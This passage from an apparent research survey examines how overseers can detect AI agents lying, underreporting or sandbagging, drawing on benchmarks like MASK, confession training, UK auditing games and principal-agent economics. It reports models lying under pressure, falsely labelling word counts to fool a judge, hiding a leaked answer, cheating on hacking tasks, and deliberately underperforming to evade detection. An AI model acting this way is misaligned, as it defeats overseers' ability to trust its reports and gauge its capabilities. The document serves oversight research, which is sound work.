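Let φ be "the work on `search-test` is in the main branch". The decision is the user's choice not to restore the branch. S causes it *intentionally* if, roughly, S would have been willing to report honestly had the user been certain to make that choice anyway. *Belief* is also defined by behaviour. Someone believes φ if they act as though they had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had they observed that it is false. The user believes φ in this sense because they left the branch deleted and would have restored it had they known φ was false. The third condition requires only that the agent lack the belief, so an agent that writes whatever sounds finished, with no view about the branch, can deceive.

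In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only that choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The opponent's best policy is to attack only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, which shows that it defends in order to prevent the attack. The opponent acts as though the signaller were strong, and would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. All three conditions hold, although nobody has made a statement.

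The signaller defends whatever it observes, so the behavioural definition of belief oddly implies that it does not believe it is weak, even though it has just seen that it is. The definition also requires an overseer to know how both parties would have acted in other circumstances. Sahbane and colleagues' program computes this by trying every possible setting of the game, which is feasible only because each game is tiny and lasts one step.

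### Asking the same model twice

A simpler way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a test of 1,500 examples. In one example, reproduced in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the model plays an Apple customer service representative who must protect the company's image, and a user demands a yes or no answer on whether outside investigators linked Apple to forced labour.

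The model answers once under pressure. In separate conversations, it then answers a neutral question about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts it also answers two related questions. If these answers are consistent, they count as its belief B. Another language model extracts the claim S from the answer given under pressure, and the example counts as a lie if S ≠ B. A separate accuracy score compares B with the truth, so a model that sincerely believes something false can be honest and inaccurate. Some examples skip the neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts.

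Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). On a sample of 150 examples, the automatic verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

Scores have risen a long way since then, though unevenly. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top model avoids lying 96.3% of the time. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" and more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows are false.

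*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a forum post, cites a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. That correction is defensible, since an actor who reads a false line isn't lying. But a customer who receives a false line from a company's chatbot may not know that the model is playing a part.

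The leaderboard's score is also 1 − P(lie), so a model gets credit when it evades the question or has no stable belief, which happens in about 25–35% of responses. *Smarter models lie less*, another forum post, objects to this, and Scale Labs acknowledges the effect. A model that lied in 20% of examples, told the truth in 50%, and evaded or had no stable belief in the other 30% would score 80%, despite lying in two of every seven cases where its honesty could be judged.

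A bigger assumption is that the neutral answers are sincere. A model that told the same lie in both settings would pass. MASK also deliberately tests only explicit falsehoods, not omissions, so it is a weak test of an agent that reports half of what it did. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a game of social deception and found no significant relationship, though with so few models only a strong one would have shown up.

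An overseer could adapt the method to the branch report by copying the session just before the agent writes the report and asking the copy, in neutral wording, whether `search-test` was merged. If the copy answers "I don't know" and the original answers "yes", the report is suspect. Because this verdict depends on several possible runs, this kind of honesty is a hyperproperty and can't be checked from the statement alone.

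### Looking for lies in activations

A model that lies consistently might still process a lie differently from a sincere statement, and a probe on its activations could detect the difference. Changing the activations also changes what models say under pressure. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three methods of steering Llama-3.3-70B's activations towards honesty raised its share of honest MASK answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

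Developers also check a model's activations for signs of concealment. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an early version that accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to have. It submitted the leaked value and deliberately widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. Internal features that researchers associate with avoiding suspicion were active at the time. According to the companion notes in *Section 4a*, such features were regularly active during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them.

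In the leaked-answer case, the behaviour supported the reading of the activations. For a single sentence such as "the branches were merged", there may be nothing to check the reading against. Lie detectors are hard to evaluate for the same reason. To measure a detector's miss rate, researchers need statements they know are lies. This requires knowing what the model believed, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.

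Wrong labels can make the worse detector score higher. Suppose a test contains 100 false statements that a model made under pressure, all labelled as lies, but the model believed 20 of them. A detector that responded only to disbelief would flag the other 80 and appear to miss a fifth of the lies. A detector that only recognised pressure in the prompt would flag all 100. If the honest statements in the test came from neutral prompts, this second detector would also raise no false alarms, so researchers would choose it.

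Using MASK's neutral answers as labels reduces this problem but again requires assuming that those answers are sincere. Instructing a model to lie makes the labels more reliable, but a probe may then detect the staging rather than the lying, as with staged betrayals. The names researchers give to features may also be misleading, since a feature named for concealment might activate when a model represents the idea of concealment without concealing anything.

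### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can also try to train the agent to say where it fell short. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that is asked to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

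In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, which fooled a weak judge. In its confession, it said it had failed the requirement. When OpenAI trained the model on that judge's verdicts, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

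In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% rate of "false negatives", or cases in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess. Read literally, that is a share of all cases, so it does not show what proportion of violations went unconfessed. If the model had broken instructions in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess even to a judge it could fool. Suppose that on a hard programming task the model has a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of cheating successfully, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, falsely denying the cheating might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time,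 admitting it has a higher expected reward than denying it.

That argument works when the model has something specific to admit. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a forum discussion of the idea, includes the objection that a judge can verify "everything is fine" only by checking all of the original work. A model good at predicting which denials would go undetected might therefore learn to confess small faults and leave out large ones.

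Confessions can also miss honest errors. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. An agent that believes `search-test` was merged has nothing to confess about that claim. But a good confession might still include "I did not check whether the branches were merged", which an overseer can compare with the log. Confessions may be most useful for turning omissions into claims that someone can check.

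Barak and colleagues caution that a model may answer honestly about everything on its list and never raise a problem nobody thought to include. In an early comparison, a monitor that read a model's confessions was often worse at identifying what had influenced the model's answer than one that read its written reasoning. Confessions also worked for answers produced without written reasoning, so they may matter more if that reasoning becomes less readable.

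*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model does that work, whereas confession training changes the weights the model uses for everything. The paper also cites earlier work in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions became more likely to admit hidden aims in adversarial tests. This is encouraging, but the overseer must still rely on a statement by the model whose honesty is in doubt.

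### What would show that belief can be measured

Neutral questions, probes and confessions would be more convincing if researchers could compare their results with a belief they had good reason to attribute to the agent. One way to establish such a belief is to control what the agent learns. Researchers could give it a tool result that lists `search-test` as merged, one that lists it as unmerged, or no result, independently of whether the branch is merged. In some runs, they would also give the agent a reason to report that the branch is merged. This would produce both true and false reports from agents that had evidence for what they reported, evidence against it, or no evidence.

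An agent can misread a tool result, so the researchers would also need to see how it acts. Before the agent reports, the software could offer it a backup that takes a little effort and helps only if the work is unmerged. If the task would clearly fail without the work, an agent that declines the backup probably believes the work is safe. A useful measure of belief would have to predict whether the agent declines, on new kinds of task, better than a guess based on the tool result alone.

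The hardest runs would use models trained to give the same false answer in the report, in reply to the neutral question and in the confession, while still choosing the backup when the work was at risk. If probes developed on other models could tell those lies from sincere mistakes, rarely mistaking one for the other, an overseer with access to a model's activations could reasonably judge the honesty of individual statements. If the probes worked only on the kinds of lie they had been trained on, an overseer could still find false and negligent reports by checking the log and the repository, but would have no sound basis for calling any one of them a lie.

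## Can low effort be told apart from inability?

An agent can report honestly on a job it has barely done. Suppose a repository has nine old branches. The agent deletes two that were merged, truthfully reports that it did not determine whether the other seven were merged, and stops. The log and the report would be the same whether the agent was weak and did not know how to find out, or was strong and could have checked all nine with a single command.

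Of the four properties, effort is the hardest to check from a single action. It is a duty, so an agent violates it by doing nothing. An agent can also violate it even if every action it takes is faultless, by leaving out steps it should have taken, and no gate can inspect a step that was never proposed. Effort is also a hyperproperty, because it depends on how the agent's work compares with what the same agent could have done.

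### Measuring effort against ability

Let V_agent be the expected value to the principal of the way the agent works, and V_null the value of doing nothing. Let V_max be the highest expected value this agent could achieve with its own skills, information, tools and time. Its effort is then

e = (V_agent − V_null) / (V_max − V_null).

This measure adapts the intention-quotient of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, but uses doing nothing as the baseline instead of the worst the agent could do. An agent that does nothing scores 0 and one that does its best scores 1. If two agents each fix 40 bugs, but one could have fixed at most 40 and the other 80, their efforts are 1 and 0.5. If V_max equals V_null, e is undefined, because nothing the agent could do would have helped.

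The values have to account for the time and computation an agent uses, because few users want it to work all night on a hopeless task. Giving up on such a task can be good judgment. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ends a run as soon as the model predicts failure. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

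An agent with e below 1 may be careless, skipping a check without intending a worse result. It may stop early, when further work would still improve the result enough to justify the effort. Or it may be *sandbagging*, which means underperforming deliberately, usually to hide what it can do. Sandbagging worries safety testers most, because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. The formula gives all three agents the same score if they fall equally short, so an overseer needs evidence of intent to tell them apart.

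### Signs of low effort in the log

Some omissions are hard to explain by inability. Opening a file takes no special skill, so the unopened files in Smyth and colleagues' reviews are fairly good evidence of low effort. A skipped test is also fairly good evidence if the agent ran the same test earlier in the session. But the agents that opened every file also missed some defects, and the log does not show whether they read carelessly or could not recognise the defects.

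Early stopping is easier to study when software scores the work during the run. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent chose to stop, typically after using about a third of its time. To see how much stopping lowered the score, they looked at other runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a second benchmark, the gain was 7.2 points.

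The agents may have had more promising ideas in the runs they continued, so the comparison does not prove that the stopped runs would have gained as much. Closer matching on AutoLab, which accounted for recent progress, still showed similar or larger gains. The agents also seem to have stopped for a poor reason, since they tended to quit just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. In 86.7% of the AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves, they finished by claiming that the task was complete.

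### Why length and time are poor measures

How long an agent works and how much it writes can be misleading measures of effort. In the AutoLab runs, the two models that stopped earliest gained the least over the full time allowance but the most per hour worked. Ranking agents by hours would favor slow ones, while ranking them by progress per hour would favor those that quit after the easy part.

The amount of written reasoning is no better a guide. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no correlation (r = −0.05) between the number of tokens and a measure of how efficiently a model's reasoning led to its answer. Kimi K2 wrote the most, but GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level of difficulty and used its tokens most efficiently. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that more reasoning went with worse answers on complex questions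 about what other people believe. On one benchmark, the best limit on reasoning was 1,000 tokens for a smaller model and 2,000 for a larger one.

Accuracy divided by length can't distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that runs out of tokens. Suppose the first finishes every answer and gets 40% right, while the second finishes half its answers and gets 80% of those right. If both average 2,000 tokens per answer, their accuracy per token is identical. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately reports the share of answers a model finishes, the share of those that are correct, and answer length.

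*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) instead examines the model's internal computation. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and its prediction of the next token may settle early or keep changing until the last few layers. The paper counts tokens whose predictions settle late as "deep thinking", and the share of these tokens correlated strongly with accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks. This share may be a better measure of how hard a model is working, but it does not show how much better the model could have done.

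### How much a bad result shows

Suppose an able agent reviews code that contains one planted flaw. It finds the flaw with probability 0.7 if it tries and 0.4 if it makes little effort. It therefore misses the flaw with probability 0.3 or 0.6, so one miss doubles the odds that it made little effort. An overseer who thought there was a 20% chance of low effort should raise that to 33%, which still leaves honest effort more likely.

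Repetition helps a great deal. If the agent misses m flaws in 20 independent reviews, the evidence multiplies the odds of coasting by

2^m · (4/7)^(20−m).

| Misses in 20 reviews | Odds of coasting multiplied by | Probability of coasting, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.6% |
| 9 | 1.1 | 21% |
| 12 | 47 | 92% |

A less able agent that always tries could also find 40% of the flaws, with results that follow exactly the same pattern as those of the able agent that coasts. After a thousand reviews, the overseer would know the 40% success rate precisely but have no evidence about which agent produced it. To infer effort from performance, the overseer must also know the agent's ability.

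Low effort can be told apart from inability in one case, when the score is far below chance. On 100 questions with two possible answers each, someone who knows nothing should get about 50 right, and the chance of getting 30 or fewer is about 1 in 25,000. A person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Forensic psychologists use such tests to detect faked memory loss and similar complaints. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test did not expose them.

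### Which extra signals are worth using

The economics paper *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers an employer who cannot see a worker's effort a, only a result x that depends partly on a and partly on luck. The employer can tie pay to x, but this makes the worker's income depend on luck, and a risk-averse worker has to be compensated for that. The best contract is therefore a compromise, with weaker incentives than the employer would choose if effort were visible.

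In one example, the worker maintains a machine, and the expected time until it breaks down equals the worker's effort. If the employer could observe effort, the best contract would call for an effort of 1. When the employer sees only how long the machine lasts, the best contract produces an effort of 0.5.

Holmstrom then asks when a further signal y would help. With f as the joint probability of result and signal at effort a, the signal is worthless exactly when f splits into

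f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a).

Effort appears only in the part that depends on the result, x, so once the employer knows x, the signal y provides no more information about effort. Any signal that does add information about effort can improve the contract, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect and use. For instance, the employer could find out whether the machine failed because of a part that the worker does not maintain. Even casual supervision has some value. To save money, the employer can investigate only after bad results, or at random.

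For the code reviews, the log can contain such a signal. Suppose the less able but diligent agent runs the project's tests in 90% of its reviews and the coasting agent does so in 30%. The coasting agent is then seven times as likely to skip the tests (70% against 10%), so one review without tests multiplies the odds of coasting by seven, whereas any number of results would have left them unchanged. Two such reviews, if independent, multiply the odds by 49.

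As in Holmstrom's account of employment, a sign of a language model's effort is worth collecting only if it adds something to what the result already shows. The analogy is limited because Holmstrom's employer values extra signals for reducing the risk the worker has to bear, and nobody needs to compensate a language model for a risky reward.

### When only part of the job is measured

Running tests may no longer indicate effort once it affects the agent's reward. An agent that earns points for running tests can run them and ignore the output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the general problem with teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. These teachers may work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

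Suppose effort on the measured part of a job is worth B₁ per unit to the principal and effort on the unmeasured part B₂. Let k be the amount of unmeasured effort that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the agent does not mind risk, the best reward per unit of measured work is

α = B₁ − k · B₂.

Suppose that, for a coding agent, passing the visible tests is worth 3 and keeping the code easy to maintain is worth 2. If k is 0.5, the best reward for passing tests is 2. If k is 1.5, the best reward is zero, because each extra unit of work on the tests gains 3 and loses 3 in maintainability. If the two kinds of work help each other, k is negative and the reward should exceed 3.

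Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract of this kind even when part of the work is easy to measure. This happens if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and the worker can shift effort freely between the measured and unmeasured parts. They suggest this is why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder in a hurry might skimp on care and courtesy. The proof relies on people doing some work without extra pay. A trained model likewise does much of what users ask without a new reward for each task, though nobody has shown how far the comparison holds.

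### Estimating what a model could have done

Researchers estimate V_max through elicitation, which means trying to get better work out of the same model. The simplest way is to change the prompt, for instance by adding worked examples. Another is to train the model further on the task. Most research on sandbagging uses models that researchers have trained to underperform, so they already know the models are holding back. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) traces this method to work from 2024 on "password-locked" models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. The gap between a model's scores with and without the password measures how much ability it withholds.

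Any improvement from training has two possible sources:

gain in score = ability withheld + ability newly acquired.

Only the first part is evidence of low effort, and the score shows only the sum.

A third approach is to keep the model and the questions the same and change what the model stands to gain or lose. If it scores 80 when a high score is harmless and 50 when a high score has a penalty, it could probably have scored 80 both times. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensities Please* with Kimi K2.6, which they had prompted to pursue a hidden goal. The model answered ordinary data-analysis questions, either plain or with a note that high scores would count as a sign of dangerous ability. It never deliberately underperformed on the plain questions, but it did on 43% of those with the note. After the team trained the model on invented documents that made the threat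 more believable, that rate rose to 96%, while the rate on plain questions stayed at zero.

The comparison works well because the plain questions show what the model can do. But it can reveal sandbagging only if the model treats the incentive as real and responds to it, so a model that scores the same in both conditions may still be sandbagging. The sandbagger was also artificial. The team had first tested 13 open-weight models and found none that hid its aims under observation without being told to.

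### The UK auditing game

The most realistic test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless they received a password. The other three did their best, though two of them had odd habits meant to look suspicious. The blue team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, then 80 more in which it could also train the models.

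| Model | Truth | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest effort | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest effort | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest effort | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing would have done better on average. In the first phase, the team said it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The rules may have encouraged exaggerated confidence, because a win required at least 90% on every sandbagger.

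Yew is the clearest case of inability that looked like low effort. The red team had padded this small model to make it appear larger, without changing what it could do. The blue team expected more of it, so they overestimated V_max in the formula and became suspicious of ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed.

Prompting was unreliable, since some prompts helped the honest models as much as the sandbaggers. Probes for deception correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests, but harmless habits in other models also set them off, so the blue team did not rely on them. Training worked much better. After training on one correct solution to a task, each sandbagger performed at least as well on that task as it did with its password. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on its hacking tasks. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35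 percentage points.

With its password, however, Oak improved by only 13 points, so most of its gain from training was not ability locked behind the password. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training. Such a rise is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging unless it is much larger than the rise in honest models. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that testers can remove this kind of underperformance more reliably than they can detect it.

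Removing the sandbagging may be enough for a tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. But the method requires a correct solution to train on and access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. The two sandbaggers came from the same base model, and a model that withholds ability for its own reasons might respond differently. Training Oak on other tests also did not improve its hacking score, so good work on tasks that testers can demonstrate does not guarantee good work on the rest.

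Developers of newer models acknowledge that they could miss sandbagging. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitors. The news site Transformer quotes the company's conclusion that "we would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging. These tests show what the model can do under pressure, and are not evidence that it holds back in ordinary use. Anthropic looked for drops in Claude Opus 4.6's scores between earlier and later stages of training and found no explicit sandbagging, but said it could easily have missed a subtle form. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that the best defence is the correlation between abilities, since a model that does well on related tasks should not fail one badly. This check would probably work better against clumsy sandbagging than against a model that is only somewhat worse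 at one thing.

### Do rewards for results make the question unnecessary?

A developer could reply that nobody needs to measure effort as long as training rewards good results. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk. Such a worker can pay the employer a fixed fee and keep the whole value of the result, and then has every reason to put in the right amount of effort. A model trained to maximise its average reward is in a similar position.

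In the code reviews, an able agent rewarded 1 for each flaw found averages 0.7 when it tries and 0.4 when it coasts. Over thousands of reviews, training should favour trying, even though nobody can tell which misses were due to coasting. The developer doesn't need to know V_max either, because the same reward pushes a weaker agent towards whatever improves its own success rate. The argument is strong wherever the score measures what the principal wants.

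Often the score doesn't quite match the value to the principal. The UK institute also tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking challenges that involve finding a hidden string. All five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Forkast reports that the evaluator METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. Such agents may be working very hard to raise the score, but their effort by the formula can still be low, because V is the value to the principal. Harris and Raviv's solution also requires the employer to observe the value of the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the employer can't observe it, incentives can fail even for a worker indifferent to risk.

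Some work, such as a research plan or a search for unknown risks, has no score because nobody can grade it quickly. A report of "no problems found" may follow a thorough search or hardly any search. Training on results also reinforces only what the model produces, so if a model never shows its best work on some kind of task, the reward cannot strengthen that work. Developers then have to hope that diligence learned on scored tasks carries over to unscored ones, which did not happen with Oak.

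### What would settle it

To test whether overseers can tell low effort from inability, researchers could prepare three groups of models with the same average score on open-ended work. One group would be able models that make little effort, another able models that deliberately underperform, and the third weaker models that try. Investigators who did not know which group each model belonged to would see the results first, then the logs, then the activations, and would finally be allowed to train the models. They should be unable to sort the models from the results alone. If the logs let them do so on new kinds of task, effort could be checked from a trajectory. If only training did, overseers could not rely on logs and would need access to the model itself.

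The dispute over rewards needs a different experiment, on tasks whose true value becomes known much later, such as research plans that somebody then carries out. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on tasks with quick, reliable scores, and another copy on the same tasks with additional rewards for signs of care in the log. They would then compare the two on the slow tasks, which neither had trained on. If the first copy did equally well, rewards for results would be enough. If the second did better, it would be worth rewarding signs of care too. If the second produced more careful-looking logs but no better plans, it would have learned to show signs of care without doing better work, much as the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example teach to the test when they are rewarded for test scores.

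## What can be enforced or trained at each level

To reward signs of care, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The usual method in reinforcement learning, called a Markov reward, is to score each step based on the current state and the agent's action, then add up the scores. Like a gate that checks one action at a time, this method can miss properties that depend on several actions together.

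### What a reward on single steps cannot express

Suppose an agent has to store two copies of a file, one after the other, each on server A or server B. The user doesn't mind which copy goes where, as long as they end up on different servers. If r₁ is the reward for the first placement and r₂ the reward for the second, the four ways of acting earn these totals:

| First copy | Second copy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
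|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | r₁(A) + r₂(B) |
| B | A | Yes | r₁(B) + r₂(A) |
| A | A | No | r₁(A) + r₂(A) |
| B | B | No | r₁(B) + r₂(B) |

Whatever numbers the trainer picks, the two acceptable rows have the same total reward as the two unacceptable rows. If the reward is 10 for each acceptable row, the two unacceptable rows average 10, so the reward for at least one of them is 10 or more. The trainer therefore cannot choose rewards that put both acceptable rows above both unacceptable ones.

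Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example of this form, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They also describe an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. No Markov reward makes exactly those four policies best. (A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state.)

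A limit on repetition causes a milder problem. Suppose an agent has two chances to email a client and may use at most one. With a small penalty for each email, sending two ranks last, as it should, but sending none ranks first. Abel and colleagues' argument implies that no reward can make the three acceptable policies (sending neither email, only the first, or only the second) equally good without making sending both just as good. The trainer can discourage sending both only by also discouraging a single email, or by favouring one of the two occasions.

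Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in tiny environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm efficiently determines whether a suitable reward exists, but it requires a complete model of the environment.

A trainer may not need to allow every acceptable policy. Rewarding "first copy on A, second on B" produces one acceptable policy, which is often enough. A trainer who wants to leave open which copy goes where could use a reward with several scores instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, except in degenerate cases, such a reward can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the two copies, one score could count copies on A and the other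 copies on B, with both required to be at least 1.

### Adding memory to the reward

The proof also assumes that the state at the second placement does not record where the first copy went. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits apply to rewards that depend on that same state. A trainer who adds this record to the state can reward the second copy for going to the other server.

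A *reward machine* adds such a record systematically. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite-state machine that runs alongside the agent, changes state when certain events happen, and sets the reward according to its own state. In the paper's example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. At first, reaching the office earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves the machine to a second state, in which reaching the office earns 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The same step into the office can therefore earn 1 or 0, depending on what the robot did earlier.

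The reward is again Markov in the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine. The agent also needs to know u, because otherwise it will receive different rewards for steps that look the same to it. A language-model agent can usually infer u from the log in its context. The trainer's harder job is to detect the events correctly, because if tea is recorded as coffee, the machine will reward the wrong errand.

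Reward machines have finitely many states, so they can't count without limit, but they can track a daily cap of 1,000 euros. If transfers are in whole euros, the machine needs one state for each total from 0 to 1,000 and one for anything higher, or 1,002 in all. Tracking ten recipients at once would take 1,002¹⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, so separate counters like those in Ray's gate are far more practical.

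Memory of a single run doesn't help with rules about several possible runs. For example, the negotiating agent must not reveal its client's limit, which is 1,000 or 1,200 euros with equal probability, and it can offer 800 or 900. The acceptable policies make the same offer in both cases. As with the two servers, under any reward based on a single run, the two policies that don't leak the limit receive the same total reward as the two that do. But here the two choices belong to different runs, so no record of one run contains both. The trainer would have to run the agent on matched pairs of tasks and reward it when the offers agree, or settle for rewarding one fixed offer.

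### Which goals an agent can learn with a guarantee

Even when a reward expresses the right goal, a trainer may be unable to guarantee that the agent will learn it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They found that a learner can guarantee, with high probability, a policy close to the best one after a number of trials that doesn't depend on unknown details of the environment, but only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met the goal.

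Two small environments show why. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a good state h with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent at g, while action 2 leads to a bad state q with probability p. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. The goal is to reach h eventually. Until the agent has left g at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in, and the chance that it sees this happen in N trials is at most

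1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001, a thousand trials give about a 63% chance. With p = 0.000001, they give 0.1%. To be 95% sure of a good policy, the learner needs at least 2,302 trials in the first case and about 2.3 million in the second. However many trials the trainer allows, p could be small enough to make them useless. The choice of action still matters greatly in both cases, because repeating the right action eventually leads to h and repeating the wrong one never does.

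A deadline removes the difficulty. If the goal is to reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds only about 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent soon learns which action is right. Changing "reply eventually" to "reply within an hour" helps a trainer as well as a gate.

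The goal "never reach q" fails in the same way, although it is a safety property, the only kind that Schneider's halting monitors can enforce. A gate's designer specifies which actions it must refuse, whereas a learner has to discover which action leads to q. Without that information, a gate would do no better than the learner in these two environments.

The theorem is about worst cases, and agents do learn open-ended goals in practice. Yang and colleagues list several ways to recover a guarantee, such as knowing the probability of the least likely event that can happen in the environment. Nobody is likely to know that probability for a company's servers.

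### Rewarding steps or outcomes

Given a goal, the trainer still has to choose whether to score each step or only the result. The first careful comparisons used mathematics problems and models far weaker than today's. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers but different rates of faulty reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 3.8% of those from the best model trained on steps.

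Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and trained a model to grade solutions to harder problems. When this grader chose among many attempts by a fixed model, its choice was right for 78.2% of the problems, clearly better than a grader trained on final answers. The researchers did not use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, although people often cite the experiment in favour of step-by-step rewards.

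Later work made the advantage look less certain. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover enough of what the agent might do, the data needed to learn from outcomes exceed the data needed to learn from steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the task. That factor can still be large, since if it were the square of the length, it would be 3,600 for a 60-step task. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many kinds of step reward on logic and algebra problems, with three sizes of model, and found that none worked.

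Step rewards are more useful for agents, because one score at the end of a long task gives little information about any particular step. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the average of several judgments of each step to the outcome reward and finds that this helps on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, reports that small models benefit from rewards that come in stages, while large ones learn faster from simpler rewards.

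Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, provide the most informative comparison. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks, and tested it on films it had not seen. One model judged the finished edits and a different one judged the steps. For each step, the training signal was

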